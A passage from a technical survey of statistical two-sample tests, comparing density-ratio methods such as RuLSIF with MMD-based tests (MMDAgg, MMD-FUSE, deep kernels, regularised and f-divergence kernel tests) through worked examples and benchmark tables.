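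The MMD baseline was also modest. It used a single Gaussian kernel with an automatically optimised width, and the MMD tests of the following decade choose their kernels better. This may have mattered on the banana dataset, whose two classes form curved, overlapping clusters. A sample that mixes the classes differs from a pure one at a small scale, which a wide kernel blurs. All ten comparisons used between 19 and 100 points per sample. On thyroid and titanic, with about 20 points, every version of every test missed at least half of the differences. These results provide very little evidence about how the tests would perform in a monitor that compares thousands of records.

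### Choosing α and the direction

Cross-validation can choose RuLSIF's bandwidth and penalty but not α. With unlimited data, the lowest possible value of the cross-validation criterion is −½ minus the relative divergence, which is largest at α = 0. Comparing scores across values of α would therefore favour α = 0, the plain ratio, even where that ratio is hardest to estimate. An analyst has to fix α beforehand, choose it on separate data, or repeat the choice in every shuffle.

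Yamada and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 with both directions when nothing is known about the distributions or when they overlap little. If one distribution is known to spread more widely, they recommend putting it in the denominator and using a large α. The R package densratio instead sets α to 0.1 by default, which allows ratios up to 10 and keeps about three quarters of the plain divergence in the running example.

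The best α also depends on the task, as an outlier-detection experiment shows. The clean sample came from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. In the mixed sample, 5% of the points came from a normal distribution centred three units away. Each sample had 100 points, and a low ratio of clean to mixed density marked a point as an outlier. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random outlier ranks as more suspicious than a random inlier.

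| Dimensions | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.926 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.894 |
| 10 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.859 |

If the distributions were known exactly, the AUC would be 0.983 in every row, because the outliers are always three units away. The decline with dimension is therefore entirely due to estimation error. The differences between columns are too, because r_α increases with r, so the true relative ratios would put all points in the same order for every α. A large α therefore doesn't lower the AUC attainable with the true ratios, and it makes the function smoother, which helps when the ratio is hard to fit. On all 13 real data sets with 50 or more dimensions, α = 0.95 had the highest AUC of the three α values. On one set of newsgroup posts it reached 0.82, against 0.67 for the other two.

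A two-sample test has to detect that r_α differs from 1, and a larger α reduces that difference by flattening the ratio. This is why the α that was best for finding outliers in many dimensions missed the most shifts in the benchmark.

### When the samples barely overlap

If the new data in the running example had moved by 6.3 units instead of 0.5, the KL divergence would be about 20, and the density ratio at a typical new point would be over 400 million. A reference sample of ordinary size has no points there from which to estimate the ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that classifier-based estimates become severely inaccurate from roughly this KL divergence upwards. The classifier separates the samples almost perfectly, so it gets nearly the same score whether it estimates a ratio as a million or a billion.

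Adding data reduces the error very slowly. Rhodes and colleagues estimated the ratio between two normal distributions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.000001, using a model with a single unknown parameter. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far from the true value, and the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. *Bounds on Lp errors in density ratio estimation via f-divergence loss functions* (2024) gives a matching lower bound on the error, with a term that grows exponentially in the KL divergence.

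Four points per sample are enough to detect the same shift. Only about one reference point in 1,200 lies beyond the midpoint between the two means, so more than 99% of the time all four new points lie above all four reference points. When they do, no other split of the eight points has a larger gap between averages, and the permutation p-value is 0.03, the smallest possible with four points per sample.

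High-dimensional data can reach this state even when no single feature changes much. If 160 independent features each move by half a unit, the KL divergence is again 20. Chen and colleagues show how the problem compounds when ratios multiply across features. Here the average of r² is 1.284 for one feature and 1.284 to the power of 160, about 2 × 10¹⁷, for all of them. Yet with 20 points per sample, the squared distance between the two sample averages is about 56 for the real split and about 17 for a typical shuffle, so this simple statistic detects the shift almost every time.

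At α = 0.5 the relative ratio handles this case well. It is almost exactly 2 at the new points and almost 0 at the reference points, and the divergence is close to its maximum of 0.5. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025), which uses the ratio at this value of α to compare generated data with real data, describes its estimation as generally robust to poor overlap. But because the divergence is already near its maximum at a shift of 6.3 units, a shift of 12 also gives about 0.5, so an operator can tell that the data have moved but not how far.

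Researchers who need the ratio itself have to bridge the gap between the two distributions. Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate data sets, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimates. In an October 2026 paper on Stein displacement fields, Liu lists several later methods of this kind but still describes ratio estimation as often fragile.

An operator who wants to reweight old data after an alarm can first check whether the samples overlap enough. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) suggests plotting a histogram of the estimated log ratios for each sample. If the two histograms do not overlap, reweighting would depend on a few points, and collecting new labels is safer.

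## How MMD tests gained power, 2012 to 2026

The MMD test that LSTT was compared with in 2011 used a single Gaussian kernel. Such a test can fail badly on Blob, a benchmark from the following decade. Blob is a smaller version of the grid of clusters on which the median bandwidth failed in 2012, with nine clusters one unit apart. All the clusters are round in one distribution, while eight of them are stretched along one diagonal or the other in the second. The two distributions have the same averages, variances and overall correlation, and differ only inside the clusters, where each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.17.

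The median bandwidth is again too wide, because it reflects the size of the grid. In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, MMD with the median bandwidth detected the difference 5.5% of the time with 360 points per sample, barely above its false-alarm rate. On the same data, two MMD tests that combine many kernels detected it 93% of the time.

### Choosing the kernel for power

The ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation, which Gretton and colleagues used in 2012 to choose the kernel for the linear-time test, also works for the quadratic test. When P and Q differ, the estimate of MMD² is roughly normal in large samples, with a standard deviation of s/√n for n points per sample. If the threshold is c/n, then

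power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD²/s − c/(√n · s)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the running example at bandwidth 1, with 100 points per sample, this gives about 0.87, compared with 0.94 for the z-test. As n grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so the best kernel is the one with the largest MMD²/s. Maximising MMD² alone would be a mistake, because multiplying the kernel by ten multiplies MMD² by ten and leaves the test unchanged.

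The analyst has to estimate this ratio on separate data, as with any tuning that uses the labels. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that the kernel overfits when there are too few training points.

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proved that if a class has a unique best kernel, the kernel with the highest estimated ratio converges to it as the training sample grows. The theorem covers choosing the bandwidth of a single Gaussian kernel from a continuous range, a case that was still open in 2012. It assumes bounded data and a bandwidth above some positive minimum.

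### Deep kernels and the price of splitting

A Gaussian kernel treats a given distance in the same way everywhere. The clusters in Blob stretch in different directions, so no single bandwidth suits them all. Liu and colleagues therefore let a neural network φ learn which points should count as similar:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) · κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · g(x, y).

Here κ and g are Gaussian kernels, κ on the features the network extracts and g on the raw data. The factor g keeps the network from treating very distant points as similar, and a positive ε guarantees that the kernel is characteristic. The procedure trains the network on half of the data by gradient ascent on the estimated ratio, then freezes the kernel and runs an ordinary permutation test on the other half.

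The table gives test power at the 5% level on three problems. The Higgs data contain four measurements per particle collision, from collisions with and without a Higgs boson. The MNIST problem compares real handwritten digits with digits from a generative model. CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to collect new photographs in the same way as the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Data (points per sample) | Gaussian kernel, tuned bandwidth | Deep kernel | Classifier accuracy | Classifier average score |
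|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs (3,000) | 0.376 | 0.403 | 0.257 | 0.399 |
| Higgs (5,000) | 0.659 | 0.699 | 0.592 | 0.447 |
| MNIST, real and generated (200) | 0.188 | 0.555 | 0.193 | 0.234 |
| MNIST, real and generated (400) | 0.363 | 0.996 | 0.646 | 0.706 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 (1,031) | 0.316 | 0.744 | 0.452 | 0.529 |

The network helps most on images and adds little on the four Higgs measurements. The CIFAR result also involves a real distribution shift. Image models are less accurate on CIFAR-10.1 than on the original test set, yet CIFAR-10.1's creators had looked for a shift with a classifier and found none.

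Every method in this table learns from separate training data, so the table doesn't show how much power a test loses when it splits its data. In the running example, using half of the 100 points per sample for training lowers the power of the z-test from 0.94 to 0.71. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* measures this loss for MMD on Blob. With 270 points per sample, a Gaussian kernel tuned on one half and tested on the other had a power of 0.394. Tuning the kernel on 270 additional points per sample and testing on all the original points raised the power to 0.845.

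Liu and colleagues calculate that the best number of training points grows like (N√log N)^(3/4), where N is the total number of points, so most of a large sample should go to the test. The calculation assumes perfect optimisation, and it doesn't help an operator with 100 records, who needs most of them for training and most of them for testing.

### Classifiers as two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier on half of the data to tell new points from reference points, then measures its accuracy on the other half. If P and Q are the same, the accuracy should be about 50%. Shuffling the held-out labels can provide the threshold without retraining.

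Such a classifier also estimates the density ratio. Let c(x) be the probability it gives that x is a new point, and suppose these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match the true frequencies. Then

c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = r(x) × (number of new points)/(number of reference points).

If a classifier is trained to separate new points from reference points, its odds that x is new equal the density ratio when the two samples are the same size. With 100 new points and 900 reference points, the density ratio is nine times the odds. For samples of equal size, RuLSIF's relative ratio at α = 0.5 is 2c(x), where c(x) is the classifier's probability that x is new, so estimating this ratio amounts to fitting a classifier by least squares.

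The classifier test is also an MMD test. The classifier gives each point a score f, which is positive when it predicts "new". Liu and colleagues show that MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50% when the kernel is ¼ if f is positive at both points and 0 otherwise. With the kernel f(x)f(y), MMD is the difference between the two samples' average scores.

A test on a classifier's accuracy ignores how confident the classifier is in each prediction. In the running example, the ideal rule predicts "new" when x is above 0.25 and is right 60% of the time. With 100 points per sample, half of them used for training, the accuracy test has a power of only about 0.6, even if training finds the ideal rule. Comparing the average log odds, 0.5x − 0.125, is equivalent to comparing the sample means and has a power of 0.71.

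Liu and colleagues compared these choices at fixed sample sizes on Blob, Higgs, MNIST and a mixture of two Gaussian clusters. Average power was 0.553 for classifier accuracy and 0.658 for the average score. Training the network to maximise the power criterion instead of to classify raised the average score's power to 0.704, and the full deep kernel reached 0.761. The kernel test gains partly because the training half only has to produce useful features, and the witness function that combines them comes from the test half.

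### MMDAgg: many bandwidths without splitting

*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) used the same data to choose a combination of kernels and to run the test, and corrected the test threshold for that choice. The correction works only for statistics that are normally distributed under the null hypothesis, which restricts it to the linear-time MMD estimate, and that estimate has low power.

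Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, avoid choosing altogether. Their test, MMDAgg, runs MMD with many kernels on all the data and rejects if any of them gives a large enough value:

1. Take 20 kernels: ten bandwidths of the Gaussian kernel and ten of the Laplace kernel, which falls exponentially with distance. The bandwidths run from half the smallest distance between a new and a reference point to twice the largest.
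2. Compute MMD² for every kernel, on the real labelling and on 2,000 shuffles.
3. Pick a trial value u. Give each kernel the threshold that a share u/20 of its own values exceed.
4. Draw another 2,000 shuffles and count how often at least one kernel exceeds its threshold.
5. Find the largest u for which this happens in at most 5% of the shuffles, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.
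6. Reject if at least one kernel exceeds its threshold on the real labelling.

With a Bonferroni correction, each of the 20 tests would run at the 0.25% level, which would lower the power of the z-test in the running example from 0.94 to 0.70 with 100 points per sample. MMDAgg loses much less power because kernels with similar bandwidths tend to exceed their thresholds in the same shuffles, and step 4 counts such a shuffle once. This is the same idea as using the better of two ranks to repair LSTT. In experiments by Schrab and colleagues, power stayed the same when they increased the number of kernels to 12,000.

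For a fixed collection of kernels, the false positive rate is at most 5% at any sample size and for any number of shuffles. But the recommended bandwidths depend slightly on the labels, because step 1 uses only distances between points from different samples. That may be why the recommended versions of MMDAgg gave 5.9% to 6.3% false positives on MNIST in 5,000 repetitions (standard error 0.3 points). On uniform data the rates were 4.3% to 5.3%. Taking the distances from the whole pool would remove the dependence on labels.

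### What the minimax guarantee promises

The smoothness s of the difference p − q is roughly the number of derivatives it has, and its size is the square root of the integral of (p − q)². With N total points in d dimensions, no valid test can guarantee to detect all differences of smoothness s unless their size is at least of order N^(−2s/(4s+d)). A test that reaches this rate is called minimax optimal.

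A single MMD test reaches the minimax rate with a bandwidth of N^(−2/(4s+d)), but nobody knows the smoothness s in practice. Schrab and colleagues prove that MMDAgg with a suitable grid of bandwidths reaches the same rate for every s, except that N is replaced by N / log log N. The factor log log N is only 2.2 at N = 10,000.

The guarantee covers the worst-case smooth difference, and it gives the rate at which the detectable size shrinks with more data, not the size itself. This rate is slow in high dimensions. With s = 1, halving the detectable size takes about six times as much data in one dimension and 128 times as much in ten.

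The theorem assumes that the two samples have comparable sizes. When Schrab and colleagues fixed one sample at a small size, they couldn't get high power however large they made the other. This matters for a monitor that compares a small daily batch with a huge reference set.

On real images, MMDAgg came close to the power of an automated machine learning test, which trains a model for a set time and then tests on held-out data. Schrab and colleagues compared the two on an earlier benchmark of 60 shifts in two image data sets, including added noise, rotations and missing classes. MMDAgg detected 21% of the shifts with 10 images per sample, 65% with 1,000 and 80% with 10,000. The machine learning test on raw images detected 17%, 67% and 87%.

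### MMD-FUSE: one statistic from many kernels

MMDAgg needs two sets of shuffles because it keeps a separate threshold for each kernel. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, put all the kernels into one statistic, so one ordinary permutation test is enough:

(1/t) × log(average over kernels k of exp(t × MMD²ₖ/√Nₖ)).

This is a soft maximum. For 20 kernels it lies between the largest normalised value and log(20)/t below it, so a larger t brings it closer to the true maximum. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains that a plain maximum would rise with every added kernel, relevant or not, and that the scale of MMD varies greatly with the bandwidth.

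The divisor √Nₖ is meant to put the kernels on a common scale. Nₖ is proportional to the average squared similarity between points in the pooled data. √Nₖ tracks the noise well for narrow kernels but is far too large for very wide ones, whose similarities are all close to 1. In the running example, the normalised MMD² is thousands of times smaller at bandwidth 100 than at bandwidth 1, although the wider kernel detects the shifted mean better. MMD-FUSE therefore almost ignores very wide kernels. MMDAgg avoids this problem because it compares each kernel's MMD² only with that kernel's values on shuffled data.

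MMD-FUSE can also learn its kernels without splitting the data into training and test sets, provided that the learning ignores the labels that mark which sample each point came from, so that the kernels stay the same when the labels are shuffled. For example, an analyst can train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs them, on the pooled sample and apply the kernels to the compressed data. But an autoencoder learns what varies most in the data, which may have little to do with how the samples differ.

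### The comparisons of 2026

In October 2026, *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* compared these tests over 1,000 repetitions at the 5% level. The MNIST problems compare 200 images of all ten digits with 200 images that leave out some digits, all reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The table shows the percentage of real differences detected. The "extra data" row is for reference, since that test used additional points to choose its bandwidth.

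| Test | Blob, 180 points | Blob, 270 | Blob, 360 | MNIST, five digits missing | Three missing | One missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, median bandwidth | 5.2 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 25.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| MMD, tuned on half the data | 19.5 | 39.4 | 55.7 | 41.7 | 9.1 | 5.1 |
| MMD, tuned on extra data | 51.4 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 80.6 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| MMDAgg | 40.5 | 76.7 | 93.5 | 100 | 58.5 | 8.7 |
| MMD-FUSE | 40.3 | 76.3 | 93.1 | 100 | 62.2 | 10.4 |
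| Classifier, random forest | 18.1 | 34.3 | 55.9 | 97.1 | 43.3 | 8.9 |
| Classifier, automated | 13.6 | 31.5 | 49.2 | 98.9 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Reflection test | 52.6 | 93.4 | 99.9 | 100 | 76.9 | 12.2 |

MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE are nearly tied on Blob, and with 180 or 270 points both detect about twice as many differences as the tuned single kernel. The MNIST rows exaggerate the gain because the single-kernel tests scaled each pixel by its median difference. For pixels that are nearly always black, this median is zero, which the software replaced with 0.0001, so a rare grey value in such a pixel has an enormous effect on the similarity.

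The best test in the table is the reflection test, a non-MMD test introduced in the same paper. It blends every reference point with every new point and adds noise. If P and Q are the same, a blend of 80% reference point and 20% new point has the same distribution as the reverse blend, and the test measures how far the two distributions differ. It learns nothing from the data, but it takes several hundred times as much computation as a kernel statistic, and the paper tests it on only these two benchmarks.

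Rolke (2026), in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, ran a large set of simulations on data in two or more dimensions and called MMD "the single best option" for two samples of continuous data. However, no method was best everywhere. In two dimensions, a chi-squared test on a coarse grid often had much more power than any other method when the samples differed only in how the variables were related. Rolke therefore recommends a small group of tests for each kind of problem. For two samples of continuous data, MMD is in both the group for two dimensions and the group for more. The accompanying software can combine several tests with a corrected p-value.

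LSTT is not in the October experiments or among the six tests that *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) treats as the state of the art. Those six are four MMD tests, one test based on mean embeddings at selected points, and one classifier test. LSTT's small lead in 2011 was over a much weaker MMD test than today's, so it is not evidence that density-ratio tests are more powerful now.

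### What high dimension does to a Gaussian kernel

In high dimensions, all pairs of points are about equally far apart. For standard normal data in 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance between two points averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of 89, so nearly all distances lie between 43 and 47. With the median bandwidth, nearly all kernel values lie between 0.58 and 0.63. Over such a narrow range the kernel is almost a straight-line function of the squared distance, so the test behaves like one with a very large bandwidth and mainly compares the two samples' means.

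Even a shift in the means becomes hard to detect if it affects few features, as in the simulations by Reddi and colleagues, because each unchanged feature adds noise and no signal. Suppose each sample has 100 points and only one feature's mean changes, by half a unit. With a wide kernel, MMD² is 8.8 null standard deviations above zero in one dimension, 2.8 in ten, 0.9 in 100 and 0.3 in 1,000.

To remove that noise, a kernel has to ignore the irrelevant features, as deep kernels and label-blind representations are meant to do. A better bandwidth can't remove it. Biggs and colleagues point out that a kernel that isn't characteristic can therefore have more power than one that is. It can't detect every possible difference, but it avoids the noise from features that carry no information.

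### Cheaper statistics and cheaper thresholds

MMDAgg's running time grows with the number of kernels, the number of shuffles and the square of the number of points. With 20 kernels, 4,000 shuffles and two samples of 500 points each, it takes about 80 billion additions.

Random Fourier features make the time to compute MMD² grow in proportion to the sample size rather than its square. The Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ equals the average of cos(w(x − y)) over random frequencies w drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. With 100 frequencies, each point is represented by 200 numbers, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. MMD² is approximately the squared distance between the two samples' average vectors, divided by 100. With 10,000 points per sample, each shuffle in the permutation test sums 4 million numbers instead of 200 million.

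A test that uses a fixed set of frequencies can't detect a difference that occurs only at other frequencies. Choi and Kim proved that the number of frequencies has to grow with the sample size for the test to eventually detect every difference. They also proved that, with suitable growth, the test reaches the full test's minimax rate in less than quadratic time.

Other methods add up only some of the pairs or compress each sample to a few representative points. Biggs and colleagues note that reducing computation in these ways usually weakens the power guarantees. The linear-time statistic takes the least computation, but Schrab and colleagues found that a test based on it needed extremely large samples to match MMDAgg with 500 or 2,000 points.

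The shuffles can also take less computation. When the samples are the same size, an analyst can pair each new point with a reference point and flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. A swap only changes the signs of entries in a matrix already calculated. Schrab and colleagues prove that this scheme, the wild bootstrap, controls false positives exactly, unlike the "balanced" shuffles that Hemerik and Goeman warned about. The wild bootstrap had about the same power as full shuffling.

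Some tests need no shuffles. They split each sample in half, compute the difference between the two samples' mean embeddings in each half, and take the inner product of the two differences. Divided by its estimated standard deviation, this inner product is approximately standard normal when P and Q are the same, so the threshold comes from a normal table. Biggs and colleagues include tests of this type among those with the optimal rate.

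Splitting makes the noise √2 times larger, so in the running example at bandwidth 1, MMD² is 4.3 null standard deviations above zero instead of 6.1. The normal threshold is also approximate, so a permutation test is safer for a sample of a few dozen points.

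## Where the two families meet: regularised MMD and f-divergence tests, 2007 to 2026

A density-ratio test that fits its function in the same kernel space as MMD also starts from μ_P − μ_Q, the difference between the mean embeddings of P and Q. The two tests differ only in how they weight the components of this difference.

### From a fitted ratio to MMD

Write the ratio as r = 1 + h, so that h is zero everywhere when P and Q are the same. As in uLSIF, h should have a small squared error under Q, and a penalty keeps it smooth:

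½ × average under Q of (h − (r − 1))² + (λ/2)‖h‖².

Multiplying out the square leaves one term that contains the unknown ratio, the average of h·(r − 1) under Q. This equals the average of h under P minus its average under Q, which is the inner product of h with μ_P − μ_Q. The average of h² under Q is the inner product of h with Σh, where Σ is the uncentred kernel covariance under Q. (Σ turns a function f into the average of f(y)k(y, ·) for y drawn from Q.) The quantity to minimise is therefore

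½⟨h, Σh⟩ − ⟨h, μ_P − μ_Q⟩ + (λ/2)⟨h, h⟩,

and setting its gradient to zero gives

h = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_P − μ_Q).

When λ is very large, λI dominates Σ, and h is approximately (μ_P − μ_Q)/λ, which is proportional to the MMD witness function. As λ goes to zero, h approaches r − 1. In the running example, decreasing λ changes the fitted function from a curve that returns to zero on the right to one that keeps climbing.

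A natural test statistic is the gap between the averages of h under P and Q. To compare it with MMD², split μ_P − μ_Q into directions, the eigenfunctions of Σ. Each direction is a function e with norm 1. Let s be the average of e² under Q, which is the variance of e if e averages zero, and let a be the gap between the averages of e under P and Q. Then

MMD² = sum of a², and the ratio statistic = sum of a²/(s + λ).

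With a Gaussian kernel, s is large for functions that vary slowly and small for functions that vary rapidly. Steep changes increase the norm, so a rapidly varying function has to stay close to zero to keep its norm within the limit.

### Broad and narrow differences

Suppose P and Q differ in one broad direction and one narrow one, and λ is 0.001.

| Direction | s | a | Contribution to MMD² | Contribution to the ratio statistic |
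|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Narrow | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.050 |

The narrow direction contributes about 4% of MMD² and about 91% of the ratio statistic. The difference along it is 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 along the other direction. The ratio statistic divides by the spread of the data and MMD does not, so the ratio statistic is more sensitive to narrow differences and MMD to broad, smooth ones.

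Dividing by s also magnifies noise. Suppose each sample has 100 points, and treat s as the variance in each direction. MMD² is then 0.18 null standard deviations above zero, and the ratio statistic is 1.7 above. Now add 499 more narrow directions with s = 0.001 in which P and Q do not differ, which brings the sum of the s values to 1, as a Gaussian kernel requires. MMD² stays at 0.18, but the ratio statistic falls to 0.17, because it gives all 500 narrow directions the same weight and P and Q differ in only one of them.

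λ controls this trade-off. Directions with s well above λ count about equally, and directions with s well below λ hardly count. A larger λ removes noise, along with any signal in the narrow directions.

In the running example the choice matters less, because a shifted mean is a broad difference. At bandwidth 1, 90% of MMD² comes from a single direction, a function that is negative on the left, positive on the right, and close to zero in both tails. The same direction accounts for 63% of the ratio statistic at λ = 0, where the full statistic is 0.284, twice the Pearson divergence.

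### The kernel Fisher test

The idea of dividing by the spread is nearly as old as the MMD test. Harchaoui, Bach and Moulines (2008), in *Testing for Homogeneity with Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, extended a test they had presented at a conference in 2007. It looks for the function f that maximises

(gap between the two averages of f)² / (variance of f within the samples + λ‖f‖²).

The maximum is ⟨μ_P − μ_Q, (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ_P − μ_Q)⟩, where Σ_W is the pooled within-sample covariance. With the kernel k(x, y) = xy and no penalty (λ = 0), this is a form of Hotelling's T² statistic, which extends the t-test to several dimensions. With equal sample sizes, the test is equivalent to fitting a least-squares classifier to the labels −1 and +1.

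With the pooled covariance, the statistic approaches a finite value as λ goes to zero, for any kernel and any P and Q that overlap at all. It can grow without limit if the covariance comes from Q alone, as the plain Pearson divergence can.

With a fixed λ, the null distribution is a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, as it is for MMD, but the weights are s/(s + λ) instead of s. If λ shrinks slowly enough as the samples grow, the centred and rescaled statistic approaches a standard normal distribution, so the threshold can come from a normal table.

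Harchaoui and colleagues calculated the large-sample power of both tests when Q is uniform on an interval and P adds one faint wave to it. They numbered the waves by frequency and used a kernel for which s falls with the fourth power of that number, so the fifth wave's s is 625 times smaller than the first's. Both tests had high power against the first wave. Against the fifth and ninth, MMD did no better than chance. The Fisher test kept some power against them when λ was no larger than the s of the wave being tested, but it also did no better than chance when λ was far above that s.

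Bach (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation*, connects this covariance to RuLSIF. Replacing Σ with αΣ_P + (1 − α)Σ_Q gives, up to a constant factor, the least-squares fit of the relative ratio. Bach also shows that if the relative Pearson divergence at each α is rescaled by dividing it by (1 − α)², its average over α from 0 to 1, with weight 2(1 − α), is the KL divergence. In the running example, the rescaled divergence is 0.142 at α = 0, about 0.12 at α = 0.5, and 0.142 again as α approaches 1, and its weighted average is the KL divergence, 0.125. KLIEP's target is therefore an average of the targets of uLSIF and RuLSIF. Bach uses this to estimate the log ratio in closed form, without KLIEP's iterations or the negative ratios that least squares can give.

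### Regularising the kernel or narrowing it

*Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2022) analyses how small a difference each kind of test can detect, for differences of a given smoothness measured by a distance similar to Hellinger's. At one level of smoothness, the smallest difference that MMD with a fixed kernel reliably detects shrinks like N^(−1/2), where N is the sample size. For the best possible test, it shrinks faster than N^(−2/3). Halving the detectable difference therefore takes four times as much data with MMD and less than 2.83 times as much with the best test. Adding λ to the covariance and inverting the sum, as the Fisher test does, is enough to reach the better rate.

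MMDAgg also reaches an optimal rate, but by using narrower kernels and no covariance. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (Hagrass and Sriperumbudur, 2026) shows that the two methods satisfy the same condition. Any difference p − q is a mixture of waves of different frequencies, and the kernel's spectral density is the weight that MMD² gives to each frequency. The regularised statistic captures the whole difference if λ is below the spectral density at every frequency that matters. An analyst can meet this condition by lowering λ or by narrowing the bandwidth, which spreads the kernel's weight over higher frequencies.

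Shrinking λ at a fixed bandwidth is impractical with the Gaussian kernel. At bandwidth 1, its spectral density at frequency 5 (a wave about 1.3 units long) is 0.000009, and a λ that small is useless when the covariance is estimated from the sample. Narrowing the bandwidth to 0.2 raises the density at that frequency to 0.30. The Laplace kernel has a density of 0.077 there even at bandwidth 1, because its density falls off much more slowly with frequency. For kernels of this type, Hagrass and Sriperumbudur prove that the test reaches the optimal rate with a fixed bandwidth and a shrinking λ, at least for data within a bounded region.

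MMD is the special case in which the regulariser treats every direction alike, so its only setting is the bandwidth. With a fixed kernel, the MMD test is still optimal when the difference between distributions is measured by MMD. It looks suboptimal only when the measure gives narrow differences the same importance as broad ones.

The regularised statistic is also an MMD, computed with a kernel that is reshaped by the covariance of the data to give the weak directions more weight. A kernel ratio test is therefore an MMD test with a modified kernel.

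### The cost of the covariance

The time needed to invert the covariance grows with the cube of the sample size. With 1,000 points, that is about a billion operations, compared with about a million for a plain MMD². Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features*, replace the kernel with random Fourier features, so the matrix to invert has one row per feature instead of one per data point. They report a small loss of power and prove that the test keeps the optimal rate with enough features.

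Shuffling the labels multiplies the computation again if the covariance depends on them. A covariance computed from the pooled sample stays the same in every shuffle, so it needs to be inverted only once. The same is true of RuLSIF when α equals the share of new points.

Another approach avoids shuffles by keeping only the T directions with the largest s. When P and Q are the same and the samples are large, the sum of a²/s over these directions, suitably scaled, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with T degrees of freedom, so the threshold can be read from a table. In *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD*, Lacroix, Michel and colleagues (2026) found that this threshold was inaccurate with 50 points per sample. They derived one that holds at finite sample sizes if the two samples are the same size and no two values of s are equal.

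The formula in their theorem gives a very conservative threshold. For five directions at the 5% level, it is at least 68, compared with 11 from the chi-squared table. In practice they simplify the formula and tune its settings on the data. They report that the resulting test controlled false positives in all their simulations and had competitive power, although it was slightly more conservative than the chi-squared version.

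All these statistics compare averages and use the covariance only as a scale. If P and Q differ, their kernel covariances differ too, and *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (Santoro and Panaretos, 2025) also uses that difference. It represents each distribution by a Gaussian over functions that has the distribution's kernel mean and covariance. With a suitable kernel, two such Gaussians are either identical or do not overlap at all, so the KL divergence between them is either zero or infinite. On real samples, the covariance is again regularised to keep the statistic finite, and a permutation test sets the threshold. The paper reports large gains in power over earlier methods, especially for weak signals in high dimensions.

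### Tests for any f-divergence

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, use the fitted ratio to build a test from any f-divergence, the average of f(r) under Q. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split each sample into two parts, and fit r̂ = 1 + h on the first parts with the formula derived above.
2. On the remaining data, compute the average of f′(r̂) over the new points minus the average of f*(f′(r̂)) over the reference points. Here f*(u) is the largest value of ut − f(t) over all t. For the Pearson divergence, this is the long form.
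3. Do the same with P and Q exchanged and keep the larger result. Repeat for five bandwidths and six values of λ, and combine the 30 results with the soft maximum from MMD-FUSE.
4. Run a permutation test that repeats the earlier steps in every shuffle.

(As printed, the formula for r̂ has the two samples the other way round and so estimates q/p. Since the test uses both directions, this makes no difference.)

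Taking the larger statistic inside every shuffle avoids the extra false positives that LSTT gets from testing both directions.

The power guarantee is weak. Under assumptions that include a bounded ratio, the theorem guarantees power only for divergences above a threshold that shrinks at best like N^(−1/6), so halving the threshold takes 64 times as much data. The tests may detect smaller divergences than the theorem covers. Step 2 matters in practice, since averaging f(r̂) directly over the reference points gave much lower power on the paper's test data.

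### DrMMD and KALE

Two further tests in the paper, DrMMD and KALE, skip the separate evaluation in step 2 because each computes a regularised version of its divergence directly.

DrMMD (deregularised MMD) is (1 + λ) times the ratio statistic derived above. In the running example at bandwidth 1, it is close to MMD² (0.047) when λ is very large, and it rises as λ decreases, to 0.077 at λ = 1, 0.166 at λ = 0.1 and 0.244 at λ = 0.01. At λ = 0 it reaches the unregularised chi-squared divergence, 0.284.

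DrMMD and uLSIF solve nearly the same least-squares problem. A strong penalty pulls uLSIF's estimate towards 0 but DrMMD's towards 1, the correct value when P and Q are the same, because DrMMD penalises r − 1. DrMMD also uses the whole kernel space instead of a limited set of centres, and it allows negative ratio estimates. The new tests combine all their settings into one statistic, whereas LSTT picks one setting by cross-validation.

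KALE is the regularised KL divergence:

(1 + λ) × the largest value, over h, of 1 + (average of h under P) − (average of exp(h) under Q) − (λ/2)‖h‖².

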